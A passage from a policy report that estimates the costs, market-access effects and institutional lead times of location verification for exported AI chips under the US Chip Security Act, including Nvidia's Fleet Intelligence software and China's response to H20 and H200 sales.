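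The comparison also omits video inspections, which CSET excluded before comparing costs because it did not consider them secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald agree that video inspections are easier to fake than visits, but include them as a cheaper option. They suggest using pings to detect problems, then following up with a visit or a video check.

If regulators use pings that way, false alarms add to the running cost. In the example, 980 of the 1,000 data centres are honest. If 1% of those fail the ping test each year, BIS has to make about ten extra visits, at a total cost of $200,000. If half of them fail, it has to make 490 extra visits for $9.8 million, which nearly doubles the cost of the whole system. IAPS thought that failures could be that common under its strictest timing rule. Calibrating the landmarks better could therefore save far more money than using cheaper servers.

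### From under $1 million to "non-trivial"

The two cost descriptions are compatible because they cover different systems. IAPS priced a few dozen servers for a software-only check. CSET proposes a central system with landmark servers, reporting servers, inspections to follow up leads, and one organisation that knows where every chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands several times.

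Some of the difference comes from the number of servers. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, an analysis critical of the Chip Security Act, gives CSET's range as 39 to 500 landmark servers. At IAPS's prices, 39 servers would cost about $0.3 million to $0.9 million over three years, and 500 about $3.8 million to $11.3 million.

CSET's choice of firmware explains more of the difference between its estimate and IAPS's. According to the R Street Institute, CSET compared three ways for a chip to sign its replies. Software would be the cheapest and least secure, while new hardware would be the most secure but could not be added to chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. Makers would then have to write and test updates for several generations of chips and many kinds of server, and IAPS's figure does not include that work.

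A government also needs staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an official cost estimate for the US Congress, estimates that the bill would create enough work at BIS for ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for exporters without licences and write reports.

The table combines these figures into a rough three-year cost for a location system. It assumes that the firmware takes 10 to 30 person-years at $400,000 each. The total is an illustration, not CSET's own estimate.

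| Part of the system | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | $0.3 million | $11.3 million |
| Firmware | $4 million | $12 million |
| Ten government employees | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| **Total** | **$11.5 million** | **$30.5 million** |

At the low end, the servers account for less than 3% of the total, so even an accurate estimate of server costs alone would omit nearly all of the cost. The total excludes the reporting servers, the record of who owns each chip, and the inspections. If BIS followed up leads with 200 visits a year at $20,000 each, it would spend another $12 million over three years.

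A location check can be a real burden on a regulator's budget while adding almost nothing to the industry's costs. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, and the high total of $30.5 million would take up about 2% of that each year. Spread over 2 million chips, the same total comes to about $15 per chip, or 0.04% of a $35,000 price.

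The cost per smuggled chip depends on how many the system finds. If smuggling continued at 450,000 chips every two years and the system found only 1% of them, it would find 6,750 chips in three years at a cost of about $4,500 each. That is less than a fifth of the price of an H100, but a chip's price only roughly measures the value of denying China computing power, which is the purpose of export controls.

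The R Street Institute objects that the technical case for pings gives too little weight to security. It argues that adding a network path to a chip's trusted execution environment would create a new way to attack the chip, and that attackers could overload the landmark servers or delay their signals. IAPS had already recommended locking the servers in cages and limiting the programs they can run. These precautions would raise running costs, but a successful attack on customers' data could cost far more than the system.

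### What the official estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Chip Security Act would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, almost all of it for ten employees. The estimate assumes that Congress provides the money. It is based on a version of the bill that would let exporters comply through location trackers, on-site audits or legal declarations, so it does not show what a ping system would cost.

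The same document puts the cost of the bill's mandate on private companies below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for 2026. This cost covers only a duty on some companies without export licences to give the government information on request, so the threshold is not a limit on what the industry would have to spend on chip security.

The Congressional Budget Office did not count the cost of the security mechanisms as a mandate cost. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, and the law does not presume they will get one, so new conditions for getting or keeping a licence are not mandates under the relevant law, whatever they cost. For example, if 1 million exported chips each needed $350 of new hardware, the estimate would leave out the $350 million that exporters would pay.

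In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would fill part of this gap. It would require the government to analyse the potential costs of chip security mechanisms, consult companies and other interested groups, and recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible, cost-effective and able to detect smuggling.

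## Costs in market access and customer trust

A budget for engineering, hardware and servers leaves out the sales a chip maker might lose. Some buyers may avoid a chip that they believe, rightly or wrongly, a foreign government can watch or switch off, and their own government may keep it out of the country. The best evidence comes from Nvidia's dealings with China since July 2025, but it is hard to interpret because Beijing has other reasons to limit purchases of American chips.

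### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US export limits on China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device.

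Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reported that the regulator gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely. TRT World (2025) adds that the regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

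The first ground was true, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The bill had not advanced since then, so a proposal alone was enough to cause Nvidia trouble in a large market. The second ground is doubtful. The regulator may have had in mind the designs for remote licensing and off-switches that American researchers had published, but those designs don't show that the H20 has such features.

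Nvidia denied the claim the same day, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. He argued that attackers would try to hijack any built-in control, that one flaw could disable whole systems, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

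Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government could obtain the keys to read what users had encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and he argued that this backdoor had weakened users' confidence.

These arguments are strongest against an off-switch that the owner can't remove. They apply much less to location checks in software, and Reber accepted optional monitoring software that the customer controls. A suspicious government has to take his denial on trust, because Nvidia signs the firmware and outsiders can't easily inspect it.

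### What Beijing did about purchases

In the week of the summons, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC because Chinese demand was too strong to meet from stock. Nvidia placed that order before buyers had time to react to the regulator, so it reflects only earlier demand.

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the guidance was strongest for work related to government or national security.

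The next dispute was over the H200, a more powerful chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow its export to China, but foreign policy experts told Reuters, cited by The Standard, that they doubted Beijing would let companies buy it. Their doubts proved correct for about half a year. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing deliberately restricted purchases in early 2026 as part of its drive for technological self-sufficiency.

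In July 2026 Chinese officials began to relent, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. That was less than half of what Chinese firms had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

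AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. At $25,000 per chip, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion.

### Separating tracking from self-sufficiency

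That $15 billion should not be counted as the cost of tracking proposals. China was already putting pressure on Nvidia before the Chip Security Act existed, and announced an antitrust investigation in late 2024. Its reported reasons for restricting the H200 in 2026 mainly concerned dependence on American technology. Companies that wanted the chip had to explain why a Chinese one would not do, a requirement that protects domestic suppliers and has little to do with backdoors. Beijing also wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running AI models, but allowed some H200s for training.

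The exception for training makes sense if Chinese chips are good enough to run models but not yet to train them. Otherwise, it is odd for a government that fears remote shutdown, since a shutdown could interrupt the country's most important AI projects.

Changes in US policy gave the Chinese government another reason for caution. The United States blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, so Chinese buyers could lose their supply even if the chip had no governance features.

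Tracking probably mattered more in 2025. The regulator named it publicly, and the August notices were strictest for work where surveillance would do the most harm. But officials who wanted to help Chinese chip makers would also have found the American bill a convenient argument. The evidence is consistent with tracking being a real concern, a pretext, or some of both.

Buyers' behaviour suggests that fear of tracking did not greatly reduce demand. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Restricted supply explains much of the rise, but buyers who thought the chips were unsafe would not have paid so much. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes a purchase that month by a university with close ties to the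 Chinese army. Such a university has unusually good reasons to worry about American surveillance.

### The competitiveness argument

The chip industry is concerned about customers well beyond China. CSIS, which sets out the argument most fully, found that American chip makers worried less about the technical cost of enforcement features than about how customers would see them. Customers want neutral equipment, and a chip with these features would enforce American law inside a foreign customer's data centre. A supplier from a country without such rules can then win the sale, even with a slower product. CSIS thought firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel might benefit.

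Trade groups have made the same case to Congress. The Information Technology Industry Council said that tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". Transformer describes a July 2025 letter in which the Semiconductor Industry Association and others called the requirements "burdensome" and warned that they might cost too much without achieving their goals. The industry also argues that the requirements could be infeasible. A broader argument is that mandatory tracking would undermine Washington's goal of having the world build on American AI hardware, because it would push customers towards Huawei.

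Jensen Huang argues that continued sales to China keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. A customer that leaves may move its software and engineers to a rival platform, so the chipmaker could keep losing sales long after the first lost order.

CSIS supports the argument with the example of the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or withdrawn from purchases, partly because of American control through embedded software. The comparison is imperfect because those governments also cited rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy.

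Buyers of advanced AI chips have few good alternatives outside the United States, whereas a country that rejects the F-35 can buy a European fighter. In 2025, the publication Transformer judged Huawei far behind its American competitors in quality and scale. A law that covered every American exporter would also stop customers from avoiding the feature by switching from Nvidia to AMD, as they could if Nvidia adopted it alone. Any loss of trust caused by such a law may therefore have little effect on sales now and a larger one as foreign chips improve.

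### Replies from the bill's supporters

Supporters of location checks answer that the checks need no kill switch. The chip keeps working wherever it is, and its reply to a check contains nothing about the owner's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip on these grounds, since Clipper was designed to let the government read private messages and required new hardware.

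They also point to a clause in Huizenga's (2025) discussion draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, under which nothing in the act requires the Commerce Department to demand a kill switch, geofencing or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions. The clause could still leave officials free to demand such mechanisms under other powers, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates it by saying the bill forbids them.

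A cautious foreign buyer will also consider what requirements might come next. The same draft would have the department study further protections against unauthorised use and require those it found worthwhile. Representative Foster's planned bill would go further. A chip has an off-switch in practice if the US government can refuse to renew its operating licence, so a promise about location checks may not reassure someone buying hardware for the next three years.

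Another possible response is to let buyers audit an open design. If the location software is open source, a data centre's engineers can confirm that it sends only a signed reply, and they can record everything it transmits. That would address most fears about the added software, but it would not reveal what the closed firmware underneath can do. Even if the chip design were open too, buyers would still have to check that the factory built the published design. Auditing is therefore more likely to persuade a European cloud company than the Chinese government.

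The third reply is that verified chips could reach more countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a government unable to trace chips must either restrict exports to risky regions or tolerate smuggling, and that restrictions also drive customers away. Huizenga's draft would have the Commerce Department develop incentives, such as faster licensing, for chips with any extra protections the department identified. The department would also compare American and foreign chips every year. If foreign supply became large enough to undermine the law, the department could waive the requirements in some circumstances.

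These provisions address the industry's complaint by offering faster paperwork and a possible waiver, but they don't guarantee sales. Their value depends on how much the export rules would otherwise restrict sales.

### The cost of losing 1% of sales

Nvidia reported about $194 billion in data-centre revenue for the financial year that ended in January 2026. Losing 1% of that revenue would amount to about $1.94 billion a year, while published development budgets range from about $1 million for a simple location check to $100 million for a flexHEG retrofit.

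| Share of sales lost | Lost revenue per year | Compared with $1 million | Compared with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $19 million | 19 times | 0.2 times |
| 0.1% | $194 million | 194 times | 1.9 times |
| 1% | $1.94 billion | 1,940 times | 19 times |
| 5% | $9.7 billion | 9,700 times | 97 times |

If Nvidia lost about one in every 1,900 sales, the revenue lost in a year would equal the largest of these development budgets. Lost sales can also recur every year, whereas development is a one-time cost. A chip maker can therefore oppose a feature on commercial grounds even if it believes the feature is cheap to build.

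The 1% figure is only an illustration. CSIS doesn't estimate lost sales, nor do the trade groups in their public objections, and there seems to be no good public measurement of them.

The table also overstates the damage in some ways. It counts lost revenue rather than lost profit. If half of the lost revenue would have been profit, a 1% loss would cost Nvidia $970 million. And when chips are scarce, losing a customer may cost Nvidia nothing, because another customer buys the chips. GPU supply was tight in early 2026, so a loss of trust would reduce sales only after supply caught up with demand.

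The policy is meant to prevent some sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. If location checks stopped this smuggling, Nvidia's sales could fall by more than 1% without any honest customer losing trust.

### How one could measure the effect

Purchase decisions would provide the best evidence of these costs, and a new Nvidia policy offers a chance to study them. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A researcher could compare their orders before and after the requirement with those of American neoclouds, which are exempt. If foreign orders grew by 40% and American orders by 50%,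 the gap of 10 percentage points would be a first estimate of the effect.

The comparison would need correcting because Nvidia announced at the same time that it would apply new US rules on remote access to GPU servers. Those rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, so neoclouds in Europe might give a cleaner comparison. The researcher would also have to separate customers who objected to monitoring from those who had been smuggling. Orders are better evidence than deliveries because deliveries depend on how Nvidia divides up scarce chips.

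Tender documents could show whether public buyers have begun to exclude chips with foreign monitoring or remote controls. A researcher could collect tenders from governments, universities and state companies, and compare how many excluded such chips before and after May 2025, when the bill was introduced in Congress. This method would miss private purchases and unpublished instructions, such as the notices Chinese authorities sent about the H20.

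Surveys of cloud firms could reach buyers who publish nothing. Asking each firm to choose between chips that differ in price and features would reveal more than asking whether it dislikes tracking, since firms that oppose a law have an incentive to exaggerate. Some versions would have only a location check, and others would also have an off-switch. If the average firm accepted a location check for a 2% discount, the trust cost would be about $700 on a $35,000 chip, more than twice the $300 of added hardware in the earlier cost example.

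### Why the effect may differ by market

Location checks are likely to reduce chip sales in China. Their main purpose is to find chips that should not be there, and the Chinese government is looking for reasons to buy less from America. But China's own import limits may already have eliminated many of the sales that a rule requiring these checks would otherwise prevent.

Governance features could improve market access in the Gulf states. Tech Policy Press describes deals between American technology companies and Gulf sovereign funds to build AI data centres, while CSIS lists the United Arab Emirates among the main places through which smugglers divert chips. The US government therefore has reasons both to sell to the region and to hesitate. If it approved larger shipments because of location checks, Gulf buyers might accept monitoring in return. CSIS warns that Middle Eastern customers could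 also look for suppliers with fewer requirements.

European buyers have less to gain if they can already get the chips they want, and many care about control over their own infrastructure. Some might prefer a local supplier, although few could find one with comparable chips today. The effect in Europe may be slightly negative at first.

The next table uses invented numbers to combine the three markets.

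| Market | Share of Nvidia's sales | Change in purchases | Effect on total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2% | −50% | −1.0% |
| Gulf states | 5% | +20% | +1.0% |
| Europe | 10% | −5% | −0.5% |
| **All three** | **17%** | | **−0.5%** |

Nvidia would lose about $970 million a year in this example. If the US government would have approved the extra Gulf shipments without location checks, the gain from those shipments would not count, and the loss would rise to about $2.9 billion, or 1.5% of sales.

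## Lead times for laws, registries and inspectors

Governments also have work to do before they can use a finished chip feature. If a chip exported to Malaysia stops answering location pings, investigating it requires a running server that detects the missed pings, a record of where the chip should be, the legal power to question its owner, and an inspector whom Malaysia will admit.

Tech Policy Press argues that the infrastructure, international cooperation and verification procedures for this do not exist today. CSIS asks whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. Location checks cannot, because a check only produces a lead that someone has to follow up.

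### What has to be in place

The first requirement is legal authority, some of which already exists. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS could impose their methods as a condition of export. A new law would mainly require BIS to act by a deadline.

Exporters then need rules that define which chips are covered and what exporters must do. BIS can write rules quickly when it drafts them in private. It published its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and all of them were in force two weeks later. Public consultation takes longer. In January 2021 Congress used a defence bill to create a register of company owners and gave the Treasury one year to write the main rules. The Treasury took 21 months, and the register opened three years after the bill passed. In March 2025, after a series of lawsuits, the Treasury exempted American companies, nearly all of the companies the register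 had covered.

A chip register would list who holds each chip and where it should be. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a register, because a chip that never responds will go unnoticed unless someone expects a response from it. The register would first need rules requiring resellers to report their sales, since few would do so voluntarily. The closest precedent is the tracing of prescription drugs in the United States. A November 2013 law gave drug companies ten years to trace individual packages electronically, and regulators then granted extensions that ran into 2025 and 2026. Chips should be easier to trace, because there are millions of chips rather than billions of packages, and Nvidia already gives its chips unique keys.

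The landmark servers need an operator whose results everyone accepts. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that issues security certificates for websites, faced a similar problem. It issued its first certificate in September 2015, ten months after its backers announced it. It relied on an endorsement from an established company until August 2018, when the last of the major browser and operating-system makers began to trust it directly. A new server operator could likewise start under the name of an organisation that BIS already trusts.

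If BIS wants private auditors or server operators, it also needs a way to certify them. Avellar and Grunewald found no accreditation system for third-party export auditors as of July 2026. The US Defense Department began planning independent cybersecurity assessments of its suppliers in 2019, and the requirement started to appear in contracts in November 2025. The department spent part of those six years redesigning the program after suppliers complained about the cost. Its program covers tens of thousands of suppliers, so a scheme for one server operator would be far smaller.

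Inspectors need funding, training and a legal right of entry. Preparing before a treaty takes effect can shorten the wait for inspections. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention began in June 1997, less than two months after the treaty took effect, but a preparatory commission had been at work since early 1993.

BIS can't inspect a foreign data centre without the host government's permission. Under a 2022 policy, if the government blocks a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put that company on a list that restricts its imports, and after 60 more days it can move the company to a stricter list. This gives the host government a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee BIS access.

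Broader agreements take longer. After the October 2022 controls, the United States pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own exports of chip-making machines. Japan's rules took effect after nine and a half months and the Dutch rules after almost 11. A treaty can take far longer. In 1998 the United States signed an agreement to give nuclear inspectors wider access, but it did not come into force until 2009.

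### How the bill's deadlines changed

The deadlines in successive drafts of the Chip Security Act show how lawmakers' expectations changed. The original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. That is about as long as IAPS's shortest estimate for building the feature, so it left almost no time for writing rules or setting up servers.

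Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the 180 days to one year. It gave exporters more ways to comply, including audits and signed declarations. It also delayed a review of further security mechanisms from one year after enactment to two, but left the report on that review due after one year, before the review itself.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). That version kept the one-year deadline. According to Rehman, it also changed "shall" to "may", so the department can choose whether to impose the later requirements.

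Three months after the committee vote, the bill's sponsor proposed adding intermediate steps. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require the department to begin an assessment on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, publish draft rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year.

| Version | First requirement | Review of further mechanisms | Latest date for requiring them |
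|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | 1 year | 3 years |
| July 2025 draft | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| March 2026 committee version | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years, optional |
| June 2026 amendment | 1 year, after a report and draft rules | 2 years | 4 years, optional |

The longer deadlines probably have little to do with engineering. Every version limits the first requirement to techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect, so none allows time for invention. The extra six months are more useful for consultation and administration. Rehman assumes that pressure from the industry, which opposed the bill, explains the change. Huizenga said in the committee's announcement that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical assistance, which gives that assumption some support.

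Even a year is tight for the steps in the June amendment. The department would have 95 days between its draft and final rules. If it took comments for 60 of those days, it would have five weeks to read them and revise the text. The Treasury needed almost ten months for the same stage of its rules on company owners. But Huizenga's amendment would apply the procedures of existing export-control law, which exempt BIS from most of the usual requirements for federal rule-making and limit challenges in court. BIS therefore has a better chance of meeting its deadline than the Treasury had.

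Rehman objects that one year is too long given how fast AI is advancing, but adds that the deadlines are maximums and urges the department to move much faster. The department could do so with a rule that accepts audits or declarations, since many exporters already keep inventories. A system of landmark servers would need more preparation.

The amendment does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so new silicon would probably have to wait for the later requirements. It also covers only chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after the rule takes effect. A chip that is already in a foreign data centre and stays there would be exempt. If computing power abroad grows 2.6 times a year, chips already there when the rule takes effect would still supply up to 38 per cent of it a year later.

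### The bill in December 2026

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, it will probably do so as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, senators put the Chip Security Act into a package of changes to the Senate's version, according to a news report that Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reproduces. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict chip-making machines.

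The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The two chambers then had to agree on one text, and American Compass describes a letter asking them to keep all three chip measures in the final text.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that negotiators could release the final text within days.

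The bill was not yet law on 4 December. Faisal notes that Nvidia, with White House support, got another chip measure removed from the previous year's defence bill. Political conditions have changed since then, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests the president may have to bargain.

The previous year's bill gives a rough guide to when the deadlines might start to run. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) shows that the final text was out by 7 December 2025. The president signed it 11 days later, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2025). If he signs this year's bill on 18 December 2026 and it follows the June amendment, the department's report would be due on 16 July 2027, its draft rules on 14 September 2027 and its final rules on 18 December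 2027. Any requirement based on the first review could come as late as December 2030.

### BIS's staff and workload

BIS would have to do most of this work on top of controlling exports of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. Its budget was $191 million in the 2024 fiscal year, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that increase to fully close the gap in resources. Transformer calls the agency's resources "extremely constrained".

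Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. If so, a staffing plan based on today's smuggling will provide too few people by the time BIS has hired and trained them.

False alarms could quickly overwhelm a small team. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to create work for ten employees, who together would have about 18,000 working hours a year. Suppose the register covers 2 million chips, 0.1 per cent of them raise a false alarm each year, and each alarm takes 40 hours to resolve. The 2,000 alarms would take 80,000 hours, or the full time of about 44 people. If the faults affected whole servers of eight chips, and BIS opened one case per server, the 250 cases would take 10,000 hours. That is still more than half of the team's time, and the team also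 has to write the rules and process licence applications.

BIS could ask companies to look into alarms first and report only those they can't explain. Huizenga's amendment allows this, since the final rule may require a report when, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The delay would filter out most ordinary faults but would also give a smuggler more time to move the chips.

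Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the most workable methods rely on private companies working alongside BIS and do not need a large increase in government staff. This makes it more important to decide which tasks the companies do and which BIS does.

### CSET's division of labour

CSET judged location checks affordable but not trivial in cost. It recommends first letting each responsible company choose its own form of location verification while the industry develops and tests the options. BIS would then either require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

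This would let companies with a working system start at once, and BIS would avoid locking in a method that fails at scale. But companies may choose whatever is cheapest, and BIS would have to compare ping times from one exporter with inventory reports from another. A trial also delays the stronger system. If the first rule took effect in December 2027 and the trial lasted a year, BIS could not choose a common method before December 2028.

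CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else. This could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Nvidia might sell a chip to a server builder, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to a cloud company that later sells it on. If each seller is responsible only until the next sale, one false invoice can make the chip disappear from the records. With one body in charge, every sale has to update the same record, so that body can notice when no buyer reports a chip.

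Chip designers are well placed for this job because they already hold the chips' keys and serial numbers, and Nvidia has just made its monitoring software compulsory for some foreign customers. But a designer that reports a large customer for smuggling may lose that customer. CSET therefore proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers. A designer could still supply the list of chips, but the third party, which would not sell chips, would measure their locations.

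The legal basis for a register is weaker than CSET's plan needs. Every version of the bill from May 2025 onwards allows the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but none requires it to. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because a later treaty could use it. The original bill let the department demand information only from holders of export licences or other authorisations, but Huizenga's amendment strengthens this power by adding designers, manufacturers, distributors and the people who physically guard the chips.

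### Institutions and engineering side by side

When engineers and officials work at the same time, the feature becomes usable when the slower of the two groups finishes:

usable date = the later of (engineering finished, institutions ready)

If officials wait for a finished product before they begin, the engineering and institutional lead times add up. A 12-month engineering project and a 24-month institutional one take 36 months in sequence, compared with 24 in parallel.

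The table below gives an example timeline that starts on the day the bill becomes law. The engineering times come from earlier estimates. In this example, the final rule meets the one-year deadline. The other institutional times are assumptions for a system much smaller than those for drugs or defence suppliers. Hiring starts in month 10 because a defence authorisation act does not itself provide money, and the next US fiscal year begins in October 2027.

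| Task | Starts in month | Takes | Finishes in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location software | 0 | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 |
| Final rule | 0 | 12 months | 12 |
| Hiring and training investigators | 10 | 9 months | 19 |
| Certifying a server operator | 12 | 6 months | 18 |
| Setting up and testing the servers | 18 | 3 months | 21 |
| Building the chip register | 12 | 12 months | 24 |
| New silicon with tamper protection | 0 | 36 to 78 months | 36 to 78 |

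The start date for the software feature depends on how quickly institutions act, so faster programming would not bring it forward. Engineers finish by month 12, but BIS can't use the full system until the register is ready in month 24, or December 2028. If the final rule took 21 months, like the Treasury's, the register would be ready in month 33, at least 21 months after the software.

For new silicon, engineering takes longer than setting up the institutions. Even with the late rule, the institutions are ready in month 33, three months before the earliest protected chips go on sale and almost four years before the latest. But if certification started in month 12 and took six years, as the Defense Department's scheme did, it would end in month 84, after even the latest chips go on sale.

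The new-silicon figure also assumes that chip makers start work on the day of enactment, although no version of the bill would give them a specification that early. If they waited for the department's first review in month 24, the protected chips would go on sale between months 60 and 102 (December 2031 to June 2035). That is at least a year after the latest date on which the department could require mechanisms identified in that review. The department would have to delay the requirement, accept a weaker mechanism or block exports until the chips were ready.

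A treaty would lengthen the institutional lead time for both features. Rival states would have to agree on who runs the servers, whose inspectors may enter and what counts as a violation, and each would have to ratify the treaty. If that took six years, a chip maker could develop tamper protection in the meantime without delaying the treaty, provided it had a reason to start before the states signed.

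Within US export controls, BIS could save time by starting some tasks early. The register is the slowest institutional task in the example, but a first version needs only each chip's identity and the country where it should be. Chip designers and exporters already hold most of that information. If BIS collected it while writing the rule, the servers would be ready last, in month 21. If BIS also began certifying an operator when it published its draft rules in month 9, the servers would be ready in month 18, and investigator training would finish last.

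## Nvidia's location software compared with earlier forecasts

Nvidia released its own location software, now called Fleet Intelligence, while Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act. Some of the predictions that researchers and lawmakers made about such software in 2024 and 2025 can now be checked against an actual product.

### From private demonstrations to a requirement

When Representative Foster announced his plan for a chip-tracking bill in early May 2025, Nvidia's public position was that it could not track its products after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, but customers could not yet get it, Reuters reported.

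The day after Reuters revealed that the software existed, Nvidia described it in a blog post as an optional service for keeping large fleets of GPUs running, with a dashboard for power use, temperature and errors. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the post and denied that its GPUs contain "hardware tracking technology". The denial does not rule out a location check, because software can estimate a location without tracking hardware.

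Selected customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, tried the software first. Nvidia also ran an early-access programme for GPU Health, a service whose functions match Fleet Intelligence's so closely that it was probably the same product under another name. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026, when Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the service was free.

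Nvidia later pressed some customers to use its monitoring. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds from outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

The table gives the number of calendar months from two possible starting points to each of these steps.

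| Counting from | Disclosure (December 2025) | General release (May 2026) | Requirement announced (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS paper (May 2024) | 19 | 24 | 30 |
| Chip Security Act introduced (May 2025) | 7 | 12 | 18 |

None of these figures measures how long Nvidia took to build the software, because the company has not said when work began. Any estimate also depends on which end date is used. Nvidia dates the tool's introduction to 2025, but most customers could not install it until May 2026, and BIS cannot expect foreign neoclouds to have it until the requirement takes effect.

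### How the software works

The operator of a data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with a token from Nvidia's website. The server appears on a dashboard within about five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. The agent reads the server's power use, temperature, workload and errors and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, but it cannot change the server's settings. The agent's code is open source, and customers can save a sample of its output to see what it collects.

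On chips that support attestation, the agent also requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them using a certificate stored on the device, and the agent sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values Nvidia created when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia's technical post on the general release, these checks run daily or whenever the customer requests them.

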